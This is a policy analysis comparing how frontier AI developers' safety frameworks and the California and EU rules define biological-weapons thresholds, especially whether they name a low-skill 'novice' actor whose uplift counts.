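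Companies could also make their judgement more predictable without committing to a number. In Seoul they promised to give examples of situations they would consider intolerable. Before it had a real model to rate, a company could publish its verdicts on a few invented sets of test results like the four above and explain its reasons. That would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and outsiders could later check whether the company judged its real model the same way.

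## Do other developers and new laws also name a novice?

Some other developers name a novice, but the new laws do not. METR's list of frontier safety frameworks includes five companies besides the seven discussed so far. Two of them, G42 and Magic, have biological thresholds that mention a person with little expertise, while Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere do not mention such a person. California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice describe the help a model might give and the harm that could follow, but they do not specify how skilled the person receiving the help is.

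These documents can be used to test a claim by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, that developers were converging on a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biological weapons.

### Whose consensus was it?

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its May 12, 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds that the published frameworks typically contain "slight variations on the same core" threshold. A model crosses this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The forum called this convergence "an emerging consensus".

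It cited the frameworks of the forum's own six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It did not cite those published by xAI, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The forum had also consulted academics and government officials, but its evidence of convergence came from companies that already discussed thresholds with one another.

In the forum's defence, its members develop many of the most capable models, and a company whose models are weak in biology has less need of a weapons threshold. NVIDIA says it isn't developing frontier models. xAI's omission is the hardest to excuse on these grounds.

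The six also agreed less closely than the forum's summary suggests. The forum's table of thresholds omits several of Meta's threat scenarios and keeps only the two about low and moderate skill actors. Google's entry doesn't mention skill. It comes from version 2.0 of Google's framework, which refers to "a low-resourced actor", so Google had stopped using the word "non-expert" before it published version 3.0 that September. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published a month after the brief, emphasizes resources. It describes developers as focusing on models that could give "less-resourced actors" abilities that only a few well-resourced ones had before.

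The forum acknowledged other differences. Anthropic and OpenAI measured uplift against the resources available in a fixed year, while Amazon and Meta used those currently available. Only Amazon and Meta required reliable or consistent results. All six companies qualified the uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each had to decide how much uplift was too much.

The forum saw "full consensus" only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors. Companies can agree on that without agreeing on when a model is too dangerous to release. The forum also recommended using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards, because information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory.

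### Five frameworks from outside the forum

The table answers three questions about each of the other five frameworks. The answers for Naver concern its first framework, from 2024.

| Company | Does it name a low-skill actor? | What triggers extra scrutiny or safeguards? | What must the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Yes, a "non-expert malicious actor" | Help to this person, or to an expert making a novel threat | Apply strong mitigations |
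| G42 | Yes, someone with "only introductory biology experience" | Help to this person, or with designing more damaging novel weapons | Substantially enhance safeguards |
| Naver | No | A system's purpose and need for safety measures | Delay deployment until it has mitigated the risk |
| NVIDIA | No | Very broad capabilities or high autonomy | Complete a detailed risk assessment and get a committee's approval |
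| Cohere | No | Worse test results than those of earlier models | Investigate and fix the problem before launch |

Magic, which develops models for programming, sets a demanding threshold. According to METR, a non-expert must be able to "synthesize a viable pandemic agent" with the model's help. A model that let a novice make anthrax, which doesn't spread easily between people, would not meet this description. But the non-expert only has to be able to make the agent, while Amazon's threshold also requires the ability to deploy it. Magic calls its capability levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

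G42 (2025), a technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, published its framework that February. Its novice knows less than Anthropic's example of a person with an undergraduate science degree, and so would need more help from a model. Models should therefore reach G42's threshold later than Anthropic's, if both companies require the same result. But G42 counts models that automate biological work as well as those that give advice, and Amazon's phrase "interactive instruction" does not clearly cover automation.

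G42's description closely resembles OpenAI's from December 2023, which gave an introductory biology course as an example of basic training. The vocabulary may have spread partly through advisers, since G42 wrote its framework with METR and SaferAI. METR also offers smaller developers a template to adapt, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

The South Korean internet company Naver (2024) described the development of "hazardous biochemical weapons" as a form of misuse and used a risk matrix to sort systems by their intended use and the safety measures they need. This should identify a system built to design chemicals, but it might miss a general chatbot that turns out to be good at virology, which is the usual concern behind a novice threshold. In July 2026, Naver replaced this framework with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). The Korean newspaper Edaily reported that Naver had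 broadened its criteria from a model's performance to the context, use and impact of its services, which takes the company further from a capability threshold.

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out a scoring system for NVIDIA, the chipmaker. A frontier model automatically falls into the highest of five categories, and an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve its risk assessment. The assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

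Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

The highest score for each factor is 4. The list of possible hazards includes weapons of mass destruction, but the formula does not include the attacker's skill. A model that helped novices could raise the likelihood score, because more people could attempt an attack. The severity score depends on how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, not on the number of victims. Two sudden attacks with permanent effects could therefore get the same severity score even if one killed ten people and the other ten thousand.

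### Cohere's case against weapons thresholds

Cohere, which sells AI systems to businesses, is the only one of the five to argue against this kind of threshold. Cohere (2025) objects that research on biological risk leaves out the steps beyond access to information, and that it doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. It also judges risks by where customers use its models, and considers some malicious uses unlikely inside a company that controls what its employees do.

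The objection about the internet is now much weaker, because Active Site's laboratory trial and the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues both had control groups with internet access. The objection about the rest of the chain is still a good one, because neither study required participants to buy dangerous materials or release anything.

But these gaps don't support Cohere's alternative, a "bright line" that requires tests to show no significant regressions from earlier versions before a model launches. A model that is much better at explaining virology has not regressed on any ordinary test of ability. Unless Cohere specifically tests for dangerous help, it could launch a series of models, each more useful to a weapon-maker than the last, and still meet that condition.

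### How many of the twelve name a novice?

Seven of the twelve companies on METR's list mention a low-skill actor in a weapons threshold. The table uses the current frameworks of the seven companies discussed earlier and the texts above for the other five.

| Role of the low-skill actor in the lowest weapons tier | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The only person whose uplift counts | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon | 3 |
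| One of several routes to the tier | Meta, Microsoft, G42, Magic | 4 |
| None, but the tier mentions limited resources | Google | 1 |
| None | xAI, Naver, NVIDIA, Cohere | 4 |

Microsoft's placement in the second row is the most debatable. It is there only because its "medium-skilled actor", who has a STEM education, resembles Anthropic's novice. The actors Microsoft calls low-skilled first appear at its critical level.

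All seven companies that mention a low-skill actor say what they will do if a model reaches the tier, but so do companies that don't mention any actor. In December 2025, METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Cohere's was the only one of the twelve with neither. Promises to stop were therefore more common than references to novices. Some of these promises have since become weaker, including Meta's promise to stop developing critical-risk models.

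Counting every company equally gives Cohere as much weight as OpenAI, which understates how often the companies most likely to build a dangerous model mention a novice. Of the seven large developers covered in earlier sections, all but Google and xAI mention a low-skill actor.

The list is also incomplete. METR (2025) mentioned in March that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments, but it does not count them among the twelve. The December list also omits the remaining four of the original sixteen signatories: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen, and none of the twelve frameworks comes from a Chinese developer, so a consensus among them would not be worldwide.

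### What do the two legal texts require?

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk".

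Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to define "risk tiers" for each of several large-scale risks, including CBRN weapons. The table compares the code with the California law on the six parts of a novice-uplift tier. Its sources are the law's definitions, as published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, and METR's extracts from both texts.

| Part of the tier | California law | EU code |
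|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Nobody specified | "Malicious actors" |
| Weapon | CBRN, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | CBRN weapons or materials |
| How much help | "Expert-level assistance" | Significantly lowering barriers to entry, or significantly increasing the potential impact |
| Baseline | Publicly accessible information from sources other than foundation models | None in the description of the risk |
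| Pathway | Creation or release | Any stage from design to use |
| Duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached |

"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, so a virologist who got excellent advice on spreading an agent through the air would also fit the definition. One could argue that the phrase implies a novice, since people who lack expertise have the most use for an expert's help, but experts often consult other experts. The law therefore covers more people than Amazon's threshold does, though only for larger attacks. A crude weapon that injured a few people would count under Amazon's threshold but not under California's law.

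The law has a stricter baseline than several companies do. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", a category that includes large language models. If a free chatbot gives instructions that can't be found anywhere else, the exclusion would not cover another company's model that gives the same instructions. Microsoft's framework, by contrast, lets the company compare its model with freely downloadable ones and conclude that it adds little. The law's exclusion also covers only information. A model that works out why a user's particular experiment failed is giving assistance that probably has no public equivalent.

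California's law lets each company choose its own threshold. A company could comply by adopting a novice threshold, an expert threshold or a test score, as long as it describes its approach and follows it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, and all three states' laws deal with safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

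### Would the EU code favour test scores?

The EU code is more specific than the California law about the form of a threshold. Signatories must define their tiers by what a model can do, though they may add other measures. A refusal criterion would not be enough by itself, because it measures the model with its safeguards in place. This may be one reason xAI removed its 1-in-20 limit from the main text of its framework when it rewrote the framework to follow the code.

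The code comes close to naming a novice with the phrase "barriers to entry", which xAI also uses. But a model can also pose the risk by increasing the impact of an attack, which would cover help to a specialist who needs no help getting started. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, notes that the code does not prescribe any particular definition of a tier.

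The requirement that tiers be measurable could discourage companies from defining them by how much a model helps a novice. "Significantly help a person with a basic technical background" isn't measurable until somebody decides what result would count as significant. A company could run a trial and set the tier at, for example, the point where science graduates complete certain laboratory tasks twice as often with the model as without it. But a trial like Active Site's is expensive and could easily miss an effect of that size, so companies may prefer a test score. METR's example of a tier for cyberattacks uses such a score and doesn't mention the person the model would help. A model reaches that tier if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

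Signatories to the code also need at least one tier that the model has not reached. Anthropic and OpenAI already apply their novice tiers to current models, so they would need a higher one. OpenAI's "critical" level is an example, covering models that can help experts make highly dangerous novel agents or can complete the work without people. Amazon's single threshold can meet the requirement while its models stay below it, but Amazon would have to write a second once a model crossed it.

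### Did companies rewrite their thresholds to fit the law?

Of the seven large developers, only xAI clearly took its description of catastrophic harm from the California law. xAI later organized its risk assessment around the EU code's risk tiers. Neither text specifies a novice, so xAI had no reason to add one on their account.

Microsoft revised its framework mainly because of the new rules but did not change its four CBRN levels. Amazon's threshold is older than the California law and has not changed. OpenAI kept the wording of its main framework and wrote a separate document for regulators, in which help to novices is its own tier. Anthropic's policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is now narrower than both legal texts in that respect.

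Meta is harder to judge. In April 2026 it began to ask whether a model could be "a material factor" in a catastrophe, and the California law refers to models that "materially contribute" to deaths or damage. The similar wording suggests an influence, but the phrase is common in legal writing, so this may be a coincidence. The change concerned how much help counts, and the same version still distinguishes between "high- and low-skill actors".

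No company appears to have added a novice to its framework, or removed one, because of either law. The laws have influenced how companies describe harm, which models they assess and how they organize their documents, but the companies still decide whose uplift matters.

### Three senses of "norm"

Whether novice uplift has become a norm depends partly on what a norm is. The word could refer to any of the following:

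- a shared vocabulary, if companies describe the danger in similar terms
- a shared trigger, if the same test results would lead them all to act
- a shared duty, if they would then have to do the same things

The forum's claim is best supported when it is read as a claim about vocabulary. Most of the twelve companies refer to somebody with limited skill, including G42 and Magic, which are not members of the forum. A shared vocabulary helps companies and outside researchers study the same kind of person and compare their results. But it is easy for a company to adopt, because it can use the same word as its rivals and still set a threshold that its models will not reach for years.

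To share a threshold, companies would also have to agree on what the novice must be able to do and how much the model must help. Magic's novice must be able to make a pandemic agent, Amazon's must be able to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and Anthropic's must only get significant help. In a single trial, a model could cross one of these thresholds and not the others. Both legal texts let companies define their own thresholds, so they don't remove these differences.

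Two companies could agree that a model helps novices enough to raise concern and still disagree about whether its safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum separates the capability that raises concern from the condition a company must meet before it goes ahead. OpenAI's condition is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while Amazon's example is that malicious users cannot reliably obtain the dangerous help.

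The California law makes each company's own commitments more binding, so companies can have different duties. A company that has promised to pause must keep that promise, while one that has promised only an internal review must carry out the review. This could discourage companies from promising much, since a vague commitment is harder to break. Publication encourages them to promise more, because customers, journalists and regulators can see which companies have committed to less.

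California may go further. The Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Developers would also have to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. If California adopts these recommendations, officials will have to decide whether the standards should include a weapons threshold and whether that threshold should name a novice.
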